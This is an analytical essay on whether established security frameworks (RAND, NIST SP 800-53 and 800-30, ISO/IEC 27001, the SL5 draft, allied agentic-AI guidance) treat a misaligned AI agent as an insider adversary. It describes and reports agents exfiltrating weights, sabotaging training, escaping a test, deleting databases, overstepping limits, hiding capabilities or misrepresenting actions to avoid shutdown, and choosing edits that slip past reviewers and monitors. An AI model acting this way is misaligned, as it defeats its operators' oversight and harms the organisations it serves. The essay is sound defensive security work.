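# Do Established Security Frameworks Cover a Misaligned AI Model as an Adversary?

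## Security frameworks, their controls, and what a misaligned model is

An information security framework is a published scheme for protecting an organisation's computers, networks and data. It describes safeguards and usually gives a method for choosing among them. An AI developer has three obvious frameworks to draw on. A report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) proposes five security levels for advanced AI models. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal agencies, though anyone can use it. *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 27001, 2022) is an international standard that outside auditors use to certify organisations.

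These documents were written with human attackers in mind: hackers, criminal groups, foreign intelligence services and dishonest staff. AI developers now also give AI models work inside the organisation, with their own logins and permissions. Researchers call a model misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from what its developer intended. Whether the established frameworks cover such a model as an adversary is a fairly practical question, because developers already run security programmes based on these frameworks and auditors already assess those programmes.

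### A research agent and its access

Suppose a developer runs an AI research agent. An agent is a model with tools, credentials and a task, which takes many steps with little human direction. This one edits training code, submits jobs to the computing cluster and proposes changes to the infrastructure, including the machines on which it runs. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that agents act through the same machinery as other software: permissions that a user delegates to a program, accounts that belong to a program and not a person, and secret tokens that a program presents to a service. The research agent holds four credentials of this sort:

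- a token for the code repository, with which it reads all the training code and submits edits for a human engineer to approve
- an account on the job scheduler, with a quota of chips
- a storage credential that opens datasets, logs and checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model; whoever holds a copy can run it)
- permission to propose edits to the infrastructure files, which set network rules, access rights and logging, again with an engineer's approval.

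The agent can reach more than the list shows. It writes the code that its jobs run, and those jobs run under the cluster's own account, so the agent can reach anything a job can. An infrastructure edit that a busy engineer fails to catch could widen the agent's access or change what the logs record. None of this requires a break-in, because the developer granted every permission involved, and had good reasons to.

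### Threat models, insiders and controls

A security team would start from a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what access they start with. One entry for this developer might be an engineer with a grudge who wants to sell the weights, knows the codebase and has a valid login. A research agent in the engineer's place would have the same knowledge and login but not the grudge or the wish to sell, and some safeguards depend on those motives.

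Someone who starts with a valid login is an insider, but definitions differ on whether an insider must be a person. One definition in NIST's online glossary covers "an entity inside the security perimeter" that is authorised to use a system and uses it in a way nobody approved. Another, from SP 800-53, covers any person with authorised access, whether or not they misuse it. The research agent could be an insider under the first definition but not the second.

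A control is a single safeguard that an organisation puts in place. For example, NIST's AU-4 requires an organisation to set aside enough storage for its audit records, the logs of who did what. An optional enhancement, AU-4(1), requires the organisation to move those records to a different system from the one that produced them, at a frequency it chooses. This is routine for most computers, but for an agent that proposes changes to the machine holding its own logs, the enhancement and the chosen frequency matter much more than the base control.

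### How the three frameworks are built

The frameworks differ most in who writes the threat model.

RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, which run from amateurs to the most capable states. It then defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably withstand OC3 attackers. To decide which safeguards belong at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from cracked passwords to bribery. The experts scored how feasible each attack is for each category, from 1 to 5. A safeguard against an attack goes into the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that attack, with adjustments where the experts wanted several layers of defence. Each level also includes all the safeguards from the levels below.

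The research agent works in two of the five settings RAND considered, the research environment and internal deployment. But RAND looked only at theft, copying and imitation of weights, so its analysis doesn't cover an agent that quietly spoils a training run. Its security levels first include insiders at SL3, with company employees as the example. RAND presents the levels to help security teams calibrate, not as a standard to comply with.

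The NIST SP 800-53 catalogue sorts its controls into 20 families, including access control, audit and accountability, and personnel security, but it does not specify which controls a given system needs. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* provides low, moderate and high security baselines, which are ready-made sets of controls for systems of a given sensitivity. The organisation rates the harm it would suffer from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, and the highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. If a leak of weights would do severe damage, the training cluster gets the high baseline even if an outage would do little harm.

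A NIST baseline is based on assumptions about the system and its threats, and it does not address insider threats. Most organisations face insider threats, so they need to add controls through tailoring, NIST's term for adjusting a baseline and documenting the reasons.

When many organisations would make the same adjustments, someone can publish them as an overlay. NIST's *Overlay Overview* describes an overlay as a full set of controls and settings, either derived from a baseline or written from scratch. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), applies to national security systems. It is a helpful precedent because it addresses a kind of threat rather than a kind of machine.

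NIST is also preparing overlays for AI, which US agencies have called "super intelligence", or SI, since an executive order of September 2026. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned use cases, including single agents, groups of agents and controls for developers. The research agent would fall under at least two of these. As of October 2026, the page offered a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, a different use case, so developers did not yet have a NIST overlay to apply to agents.

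ISO/IEC 27001 leaves the threat model to the organisation. It specifies a management system, with processes for finding risks, treating them and checking the results. The organisation sets the scope, assesses its own risks and decides which controls it needs. It then compares its choice with Annex A, a reference list of controls, to make sure it has overlooked nothing. It records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, with a reason for each Annex A control it left out, and the owner of each risk accepts what remains of it. An organisation claiming conformity must follow the process rules, but no individual Annex A control is compulsory.

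According to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the 2022 edition has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition, grouped under four themes: organisational, people, physical and technical. The people theme includes screening and a disciplinary process, neither of which has an obvious meaning for the research agent. The agent appears in the developer's paperwork only if someone thought to include it in the risk assessment.

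RAND criticises that kind of freedom because, without a shared threat model, organisations can arrive at very different ideas of what counts as secure. It also concedes that a prescriptive scheme can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs. Both weaknesses matter when the adversary is new. A prescriptive framework omits the research agent until somebody revises the text, while a flexible one can already cover the agent but doesn't ensure that anyone will apply it that way. A developer also cannot treat one framework as a substitute for another. NIST publishes a mapping between SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 but warns readers not to assume that mapped controls are equivalent.

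### Hijacked, mistaken and misaligned models

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses "misaligned" for a model whose goals, and therefore actions, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. The word does not imply malice or awareness. This fits with existing security practice, since *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), already counts complacent and unintentional acts alongside malicious ones.

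Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. This seems right about the possible damage, since a leaked checkpoint can do the same harm whether a person or a model leaks it. It is less convincing about defence, because some insider controls depend on a person's motives or history. A criminal record check, for example, can't be applied to the research agent. Their evidence also comes largely from research settings, where models have sabotaged tasks, lied to overseers and tried to copy out their own weights. They caution that such results do not establish how models will behave once deployed, though they also cite occasional anomalies in real use.

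Security teams easily confuse misalignment with two other problems. Suppose the logs show that the research agent copied a checkpoint to a server outside the company. There are at least three possible explanations.

The agent may have been following an outsider's instructions, in which case the model was hijacked and the adversary is still a person. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in a software package or web page, and the agent reads it while working and carries it out. TechInformed, reporting on government guidance about agents, describes the general pattern as a "confused deputy", in which an actor with few privileges manipulates a trusted agent into doing what the actor could not do directly. The logs can look legitimate because the action runs under the agent's own identity.

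Or the agent may have mistaken the outside server for the company's backup because a configuration file listed an old address. Such a mistake involves no adversary, though it can be ruinous. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent at the software company PocketOS encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups.

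In the remaining story, the copy serves a goal that nobody gave the agent. Perhaps training rewarded finished experiments so heavily that the agent treats the company's limits on computing as obstacles and gets round them by putting a checkpoint on rented machines. Something similar has already happened. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that in July 2026 agents built on OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the platform Hugging Face to get solutions to problems they could not solve, and that OpenAI researchers traced the behaviour to training that had rewarded it.

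For a defender, the cases differ in what happens after the first fix. If the defender cuts off the outsider's channel, a hijacked agent goes back to its normal work. If the defender corrects the address, the mistaken copy does not recur, because errors do not seek out the weakest point in the defences. A misaligned agent that finds one route closed may try another, so its harmful actions will tend to concentrate where the controls are weakest. Human attackers behave the same way, which is the reason to treat the model as an adversary. The boundary between misalignment and error is not sharp. The PocketOS agent, for example, pursued its task by means its owner would never have approved, which could be called a mild case of misalignment.

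Official definitions only partly separate a misaligned model from a hijacked or mistaken one. In October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that "uninstructed" excludes anything an adversary directed, so the definition does not cover prompt injection or deliberately backdoored models. An agent that broke a significant rule by mistake would still seem to qualify. A separate NIST road map on incident response, which MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* summarises, also groups mistakes with misalignment. One possible part of the planned guidance would deal with cybersecurity incidents, and another with misuse, malfunction and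 other unintended actions.

Some practitioners doubt that it is practical to distinguish hijacking from other causes. A specialist at the identity-security company BeyondTrust, cited by Lebanon24, says that investigators in the middle of an incident have a record of the agent's identity, permissions and actions but usually don't know its intent. This is a fair objection in the first hours of an investigation, when the team should revoke the agent's credentials whatever the cause. It is weaker when a team is designing controls, because filtering hostile text out of what the research agent reads is a sound defence against hijacking but does not address a goal the agent acquired in training.

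The adversary here is a misaligned model, meaning one that has legitimate access and pursues a goal its operator did not intend, with no outsider directing it. The question about it has two parts, which can have different answers.

A framework can explicitly name a misaligned model as an adversary, as the October 2026 definition of a control incident does. It can also allow for one without naming it, as NIST's wording about entities does, or implicitly exclude it, as the wording about persons does.

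The other part concerns each control, because whether a framework mentions AI doesn't determine whether its safeguards work against the research agent. Some controls work unchanged. For example, the hardware limit that RAND lists at SL4 on how fast data leaves the weight store applies no matter who sends the data. Others need new settings. Moving audit records to another system once a night may be enough for an employee whose misconduct unfolds over weeks, but an agent can issue a great many commands between transfers. Still others rely on an assumption that doesn't hold for an agent, such as the disciplinary process in Annex A, which deters people because they could lose their jobs.

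## Whom each framework counts as an adversary

Security frameworks rarely state that they assume a human attacker. A reader can usually find the assumption in four places:

- The scope statement sets out which losses matter. If a text deals only with theft, a saboteur is not an adversary under it.
- The definitions of "insider" and "user" settle who can hold access. "Person", "individual" and "employee" shut a model out, while "entity", "process" and "account" may let it in.
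- The list of threat sources shows where an assessor would file the model, which could be next to the spies or next to the failing disk drives.
- The tests, meaning the exercises or scores by which somebody decides that a defence is good enough, show which attacker the writers had in mind.

Searching for the word "AI" is a poor shortcut. Recent security texts mention AI constantly, mostly as something to protect.

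Checking each text against the same two cases makes the texts easier to compare. In the first case, the research agent copies a checkpoint to a server outside the company, for a goal nobody gave it. In the second, it makes small changes to the training code so that a run produces a worse model, but sends nothing outside the company.

### RAND's reports on weights and on algorithmic insights

RAND's 2024 report on model weights counts a stolen checkpoint as a loss but does not cover a spoiled training run. RAND acknowledges that integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate interfaces also matter, but leaves them to others. Its list of attacks omits data poisoning and most prompt injection because they are unlikely to be part of a weight theft.

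RAND places insiders, such as a senior member of the research team or disgruntled employees, in its middle category of attackers, OC3. It says they have far fewer resources than the criminal groups in that category but much better access. The methods it lists under human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired, are all ways for an outsider to work through a person.

The scoring assumes the same view of the attacker. RAND asked experts rating an attack's feasibility to consider whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks. An expert can make a decent guess about an employee who might go to prison, but it is much less clear what to guess for the research agent.

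This omission was understandable in 2024, but it is more striking in the follow-up of July 2026, when developers were already using agents widely. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's method from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the earlier report, and defines five insight security levels to match the five categories of attacker. It again covers confidentiality, and includes integrity and availability only where they affect confidentiality.

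This report treats AI systems mainly as channels through which secrets leak. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a protected technique to an engineer who isn't authorized to see it. An adversary may also poison a model's training data so that the model copies secrets to a less secure place when it encounters a trigger. The model in the first case isn't hostile, and the adversary in the second is whoever poisoned the data.

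The codebook that RAND's researchers used to sort their workshop and interview notes has an entry called "Misaligned AI exfiltration", for scenarios in which a system leaks data or insights because of misalignment or unintended behaviour. None of the 44 vectors corresponds to it, possibly because of the rules for including a vector. A vector had to advance an attacker directly towards the insights and need security measures that other vectors did not. The research agent fits the first rule awkwardly, because it can already read all the training code and has nothing left to advance towards. The make-up of the expert group may also have mattered, since three of the 20 participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks and one had expertise in AI safety.

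The 2026 report does not treat AI agents as insiders, although some of its wording and controls would apply to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define unauthorised transfer by what happens to the information, whatever credentials the attacker holds, so the definition fits an agent as well as an engineer. At the third level, they recommend software that learns the normal behaviour of "users, service accounts, and critical systems" and flags departures from it. This control would cover the research agent, which works through service accounts. Other insider measures at that level, such as screening new hires and spot-checking employees' workspaces, would not apply to the agent.

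The fourth level bans developers who work with sensitive insights from using AI coding assistants that communicate with an outside vendor. Assistants that run on the company's own machines, such as the research agent, remain acceptable, so the ban is evidently meant to protect against the vendor, not the assistant.

This matters more for insights than for weights. Weights are huge, so a developer can make them hard to move, but some valuable insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. RAND's main protection for insights is compartmentalisation, under which each team sees only what its work requires. An agent that can read the entire repository has access to every compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that coding assistants may have broader permissions than any single user, but they discuss what an assistant might reveal to people, not what it might do by itself.

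### NIST's users, processes and individuals

The control families in SP 800-53 differ in whom they cover. The access controls apply to processes as well as people. AC-6, the least-privilege control (giving each user only the access its task needs), covers "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)". The research agent's jobs are processes, so the developer can limit them under AC-6 as written.

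The personnel controls apply to individuals. PS-3 requires an organisation to screen individuals before authorising their access, PS-4 covers the end of employment, including an exit interview, and PS-6 requires people to sign access agreements. AC-5, an access control on separation of duties (splitting a sensitive operation so that no single party can complete it alone), also refers to the duties of individuals. A developer that read AC-5 literally could satisfy it by separating its engineers' duties while one AI agent writes a change, runs the tests and reports the results.

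The phrase "on behalf of users" also assumes that a user wanted whatever the process does, or at least answers for it. Under that assumption, the engineer who launched the research agent is the party to watch. But a misaligned agent uses the engineer's authority for something the engineer doesn't want. The technical limit still holds, because the computer checks only permissions, but the log entry becomes weaker evidence of who is responsible.

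The assumption is plainer in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), which many organisations use to decide what to worry about. It sorts threat sources into four types:

| Type of threat source | Examples in SP 800-30 | What the assessor rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | outsiders, insiders, groups, competitors, suppliers, nation states | capability, intent and targeting |
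| Accidental | mistakes by users and administrators | range of effects |
| Structural | failures of equipment, environmental controls and software | range of effects |
| Environmental | fires, floods, power and telecommunications outages | range of effects |

The guide lists individuals, groups, organisations and states as adversaries. It lists software under structural sources, a category meant for failures caused by ageing, exhausted resources and conditions outside the expected range. An assessor who follows the list will therefore classify the research agent as a structural source, alongside equipment, rather than as an adversary.

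Classifying the agent under the structural category can lead an assessor to underestimate the risk, because the category gives no reason to check whether the agent chooses edits that evade the safeguards. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reviewer catches nine out of ten harmful edits to the infrastructure, and log monitoring catches nine out of ten of those the reviewer misses. If harmful edits arise at random, like faults, one in a hundred survives both checks. But if the agent has seen enough past reviews to know which kinds of edit the reviewer approves, and submits only those, the reviewer catches almost none and about one in ten survives. If the agent has also worked out what the monitoring ignores, the share is higher still.

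SP 800-30 offers its list as an example, and organisations may change it. An assessor could add the research agent under adversarial sources and rate its capability, intent and targeting. "Intent" would need some interpretation, but a tendency to pursue a goal against the operator's wishes would serve the same purpose in the assessment.

NIST's planned AI overlays, now called COSIS (COSAiS until October 2026), could settle whether SP 800-53 counts a misaligned model as an adversary. They are to cover generative assistants, predictive systems, agents and developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agents as systems that can reason, plan and adapt, and that make decisions and act with limited human supervision. This description fits the research agent, and it also fits something that could work around a control.

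The same page, however, presents the controls as a way of managing risk *to* AI systems, with methods similar to those for any other software. For the developer use case, NIST intends to draw on its guidance about secure development and about misuse, which means people using a model to cause harm. This doesn't exclude a misaligned agent, because the overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and a spoiled training run is a loss of integrity whoever causes it. But the emphasis is on defending the agent, and a project with that emphasis can produce a long list of good controls without considering the agent as the attacker.

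NIST had not published an agent overlay as of October 2026, so there is little text to judge. The planned overlays also assume the moderate baseline, but the research agent's cluster would probably need the high one. NIST helped write the October 2026 definition of a control incident, so it is clearly aware of the problem, but its catalogue of controls does not yet cover it.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and the adversary nobody has to consider

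ISO/IEC 27001 does not list attackers. It requires each organisation to identify its own risks of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability. The accompanying vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 27000, defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident. That definition can include a model as well as a person, so the copied checkpoint and the spoiled run both fit without reinterpretation. Judged on wording alone, ISO/IEC 27001 covers a misaligned model more easily than the other older frameworks do.

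Nothing in the framework prompts an organisation to consider a misaligned model as a threat. Two developers with identical research agents could both follow its process and produce different risk registers. One, whose alignment team talks to its security team, might record the risk that the agent pursues goals of its own. The other might list only phishing, ransomware, lost laptops and resentful staff. Each could justify its controls by pointing to the risks it found.

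Control 5.7 in Annex A, added in the 2022 edition, has organisations collect and analyse information about threats. This might prompt a developer to consider whether its own model could be an adversary, since one that read widely for this purpose would come across reports of AI agents evading their operators' controls. But threat intelligence usually means news about hackers and vulnerabilities, and 5.7 doesn't specify where to look.

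### Two texts from 2026 that do mention misalignment

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the clearest about whom it counts as an adversary. In this draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a developer would need for RAND's highest security level and write the requirements as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the leading AI companies. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026.

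The main adversary in the draft is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states, with the equivalent of a thousand experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. But the threat model also covers misaligned or compromised models that may try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. Thiergart and colleagues call these models "a distinct form of insider threat". The actor and both test cases are therefore in scope. The setting also fits, since the draft's primary use case is a company close to automating AI research.

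The draft names this adversary but postpones the defences specific to it, on the grounds that defences against misaligned models overlap substantially with those against nation states. It says future revisions will probably address the threat more directly. Version 0.1 may also postpone these defences partly because it concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised hardware, and a developer can change an agent's permissions much faster than it can build a secure facility.

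The overlap seems large for the copied checkpoint, because a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights works the same way against a foreign spy and the research agent. It looks smaller for the spoiled training run. Much of the defence against a foreign service is keeping its people out and vetting those who come in. But the research agent is already inside, with permission to propose code changes, and the draft's personnel tiers rely on interviews, confidentiality agreements and restrictions after employment.

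In the draft, which physical security rules apply depends on whether a developer is worried only about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, "autonomy threats" and the theft of algorithms. This suggests that Thiergart and colleagues expect the threat from models to change some requirements. Until a revision spells out the other changes, a developer could adopt the whole draft and include a misaligned model in its threat model, but have no controls written specifically for that adversary.

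The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the government guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under a heading on "goal misalignment", the guidance describes an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. It also warns that some systems have hidden their capabilities or intentions, and that an agent may conceal a vulnerability it has found or misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

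This nearly describes a misaligned adversary, but the guidance uses the language of adversaries only for people. An agent becomes an "insider threat" when a malicious actor exploits it, and "rogue agents" are agents that somebody has compromised, for example through stolen credentials or a tampered supply chain. The agent does not pursue a goal of its own in any of the five worked scenarios in the discussion of risks. Malicious outsiders drive two of them and a malicious employee drives a third. Of the other two, one starts from a design flaw and the other from an untraceable error.

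The agencies treat misalignment as something that happens in practice. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the category to news reports that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Although the stakes were small, the case is relevant because the assistant had a legitimate task and legitimate access but completed the task in a way its user had not approved.

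Some of the recommendations in the May guidance, such as keeping agents from writing to logs and prohibiting them from changing their own privileges, would suit the research agent well, whatever the threat is called. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out the research agent altogether, because editing the training code of a frontier model is neither. The guidance was therefore not written for developers running such an agent.

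### Whether risk-based frameworks already cover any threat

Many security professionals would object that this close reading misses how frameworks work. NIST's tailoring and ISO's risk assessment exist so that an organisation can add threats that nobody foresaw when the framework was written. The definition of risk did not change when companies moved to cloud computing. If a developer thinks its research agent might act against it, the developer can record that threat in its risk register today and choose controls for it. On this view, the gap is in some organisations' risk registers, not in the frameworks.

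The May guidance partly supports the objection. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say they want organisations to handle AI security within their established frameworks, arguing that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. A separate discipline would risk losing what security teams already know about access, monitoring and layered defence. But the guidance also warns that governance designed for human actors doesn't always apply to autonomous agents, which is a large exception when the agent is the threat.

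The objection is right about what the frameworks permit, but weaker about what happens in practice, because each step carries over the attacker assumed in the step before. An organisation starts from a baseline, and NIST's baselines leave insider threats to be addressed through tailoring. The organisation then tailors the baseline to its own list of threats, which probably began as a template, and an assessor tests the controls it selected. If the list omits the research agent, nobody selects controls with it in mind, and the assessor finds that every selected control works, with nothing in the results to show the omission.

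RAND's 2026 report shows that even specialists can leave misaligned AI out of a security framework. RAND built its security levels by matching measures to attack vectors, so once misaligned AI had dropped out of the vectors, no measure addressed it by name. A team that calibrates its defences against those levels would not learn from them that the subject had ever come up.

Other writers have also seen that organisations need prompting to consider AI threats. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, builds on NIST's standards to make sure that organisations systematically identify AI-specific threats when they select and assess controls. There would be little need for this if the ordinary process identified those threats reliably. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) draw on personnel security to consider a trusted AI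 insider that causes harm to achieve its goals. They think it inevitable that security practitioners will increasingly have to defend against such insiders. Pistillo and colleagues observe that existing government insider-risk policies have yet to adapt to misaligned models.

None of this is strong evidence about how often organisations miss the threat. A survey of actual risk registers would be much better, and it might show that the leading AI developers already include their own models while the companies that buy agents from them do not. Still, the argument from the process seems sound, and the remedy is cheap. A developer can add an entry to its risk assessment along these lines:

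- **Source:** the research agent, pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, with no outsider directing it
- **Starting access:** the code repository, job scheduler, storage and infrastructure files, plus anything its jobs can reach
- **Possible losses:** copied weights or techniques, altered training code or logs, and computing time diverted from other work
- **Behaviour to assume:** it may try another route when a control blocks it.

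The last line is the most important because it moves the agent out of the category of failing equipment. An organisation can write this entry under any of the frameworks, but only the SL5 draft itself presents the model as an insider.

| Text | Whom it treats as the adversary | Verdict on a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, weights report (2024) | outside attackers and employees who want the weights | leaves it out |
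| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) | the same attackers, seeking insights; AI tools are channels for leaks | leaves it out |
| SP 800-53, access controls | users and processes acting for them | allows for it |
| SP 800-53, personnel controls | individuals | leaves it out |
| SP 800-30, example threat list | individuals, groups, organisations and states | leaves it out unless the assessor adds it |
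| NIST, COSIS overlays | not yet settled for agents | allows for it, with no agent overlay as of October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | whatever the organisation identifies | allows for it without a prompt |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 draft v0.1 | leading states, plus misaligned or compromised models | names it, but defers specific defences |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 guidance | malicious people, including those who exploit agents | names the behaviour as a risk, but not the model as an insider |

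## Placing a misaligned model on attacker capability scales

A risk-register entry for the research agent also needs an estimate of the agent's capability, because a defence that stops an amateur may not stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND and NIST offer scales for rating attackers, but they designed them for people and organisations, and a model has a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses.

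### Five categories of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) ranks operations, so the same intelligence service can fall into OC4 for a routine target and OC5 for one it badly wants. The report gives rough figures for the people, time and money in each category.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | one person with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | no infrastructure or access |
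| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | one broadly capable person | several weeks | up to $10,000 | own hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major infrastructure but no access; insiders have fewer resources and less expertise, but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
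| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | years | up to $1 billion | infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus state help |

The names are only illustrations, and the figures take precedence over them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the figures unchanged in July 2026.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom were senior staff at frontier AI companies. The others were six government specialists in national security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND included an attack in its list of 38 if it found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

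The feasibility scores represent the probability that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The imagined victim is an average technology company with only basic security. For each attack, the score describes whichever member of the category is best at it.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND used what it calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about state attackers.

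### NIST's scales for capability, intent and targeting

The three scales in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) use the same five ratings, with optional numbers from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (0–4) | very limited resources, expertise and opportunities | to disrupt, deface or take over systems, without worrying about detection | may have no particular target |
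| Low (5–20) | limited resources, expertise and opportunities | to get sensitive information or disrupt systems, without worrying about detection | looks for easy targets within a class of valuable organisations |
| Moderate (21–79) | moderate resources and expertise, enough for several successful attacks | to get or change specific information, or disrupt systems, from a foothold inside; tries to avoid detection | persistently targets specific organisations, using public information |
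| High (80–95) | sophisticated expertise and significant resources, enough for coordinated attacks | to undermine critical parts of a core mission, now or later; very concerned about detection | uses reconnaissance to target specific functions and staff |
| Very high (96–100) | very sophisticated expertise and ample resources, enough for continuous coordinated attacks | to cripple or destroy a core mission; worries about detection only if it would get in the way | also uses what it learned from attacks, and may target suppliers and partners |

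Separate scales suit a model better than a single scale, but each still combines factors that go together in people and may not in a model. The capability scale, for example, combines expertise, resources and opportunities. The research agent has plenty of expertise and opportunities but almost no resources of its own, so an assessor could defend any capability rating from low to high.

The intent scale combines how much damage an adversary wants to do with how much it cares about being detected. An agent that copies a checkpoint to get more computing time may not want to damage the company, yet it may hide the copy as carefully as a spy would. The top ratings on the targeting scale depend on reconnaissance. The agent already knows a great deal about the developer's systems because it reads the code and infrastructure files as part of its job.

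The assessor uses the ratings to estimate how likely the adversary is to start an attack and how likely an attack, once started, is to do harm, then combines the two into an overall likelihood. NIST lets the organisation choose the rule for combining them, provided it makes the rule explicit, and this choice can determine the result. Suppose an assessor thinks the research agent is very unlikely to try to copy a checkpoint but very likely to succeed if it tries. The overall likelihood is very low if the rule takes the lower value, very high if it takes the higher, and somewhere between if it takes a weighted average.

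NIST also allows an assessor to assume that an adversary will attempt anything that could do harm, and to consider only the chance of success. This seems the best rule for choosing defences against a model, because a developer can measure a model's skill much more easily than its intent. But the assumption would exaggerate the danger from a well-behaved model, so it is a poor way to compare the risk from a model with the risk from ransomware or fire.

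NIST's guidance on whether an adversary will start an attack also fits people better than agents. NIST does not expect adversaries to attempt attacks they know are beyond their capabilities or expect to fail. An agent may lose very little by trying, so a developer should probably expect more attempts that are unlikely to succeed.

### Why a model doesn't fit a cumulative scale

RAND describes its categories as "monotonic", meaning that each includes all the capacities of the categories below it. The feasibility scores have the same shape. None of the 38 attacks gets harder as the attacker moves up the scale, as these examples illustrate:

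| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access after getting in | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

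This is a fair simplification for human organisations. A state that can assemble a team to find unknown software flaws can also pay a bribe or send someone to the building. A model might analyse code as well as that team but have no physical presence, money or recruits.

Judging by the scores, most of the attacks that only states can carry out depend on things a model lacks. Nine of the 38 attacks score 1 for every category up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, although the report's text gives the number as eight. Six of the nine require physical access, force, or influence over people and organisations.

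RAND anticipated that some attackers would fit its categories badly, and it advises readers to find the category that "best fits" an operation and then adjust their defences where the details differ. For the research agent, these adjustments are large enough to make up most of the work.

### What models could do in December 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, a fictional company's network. AISI gave the network stronger security controls than its earlier ranges had and didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. Two OpenAI models still took control of the network's research systems without human help.

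Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short one more. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools.

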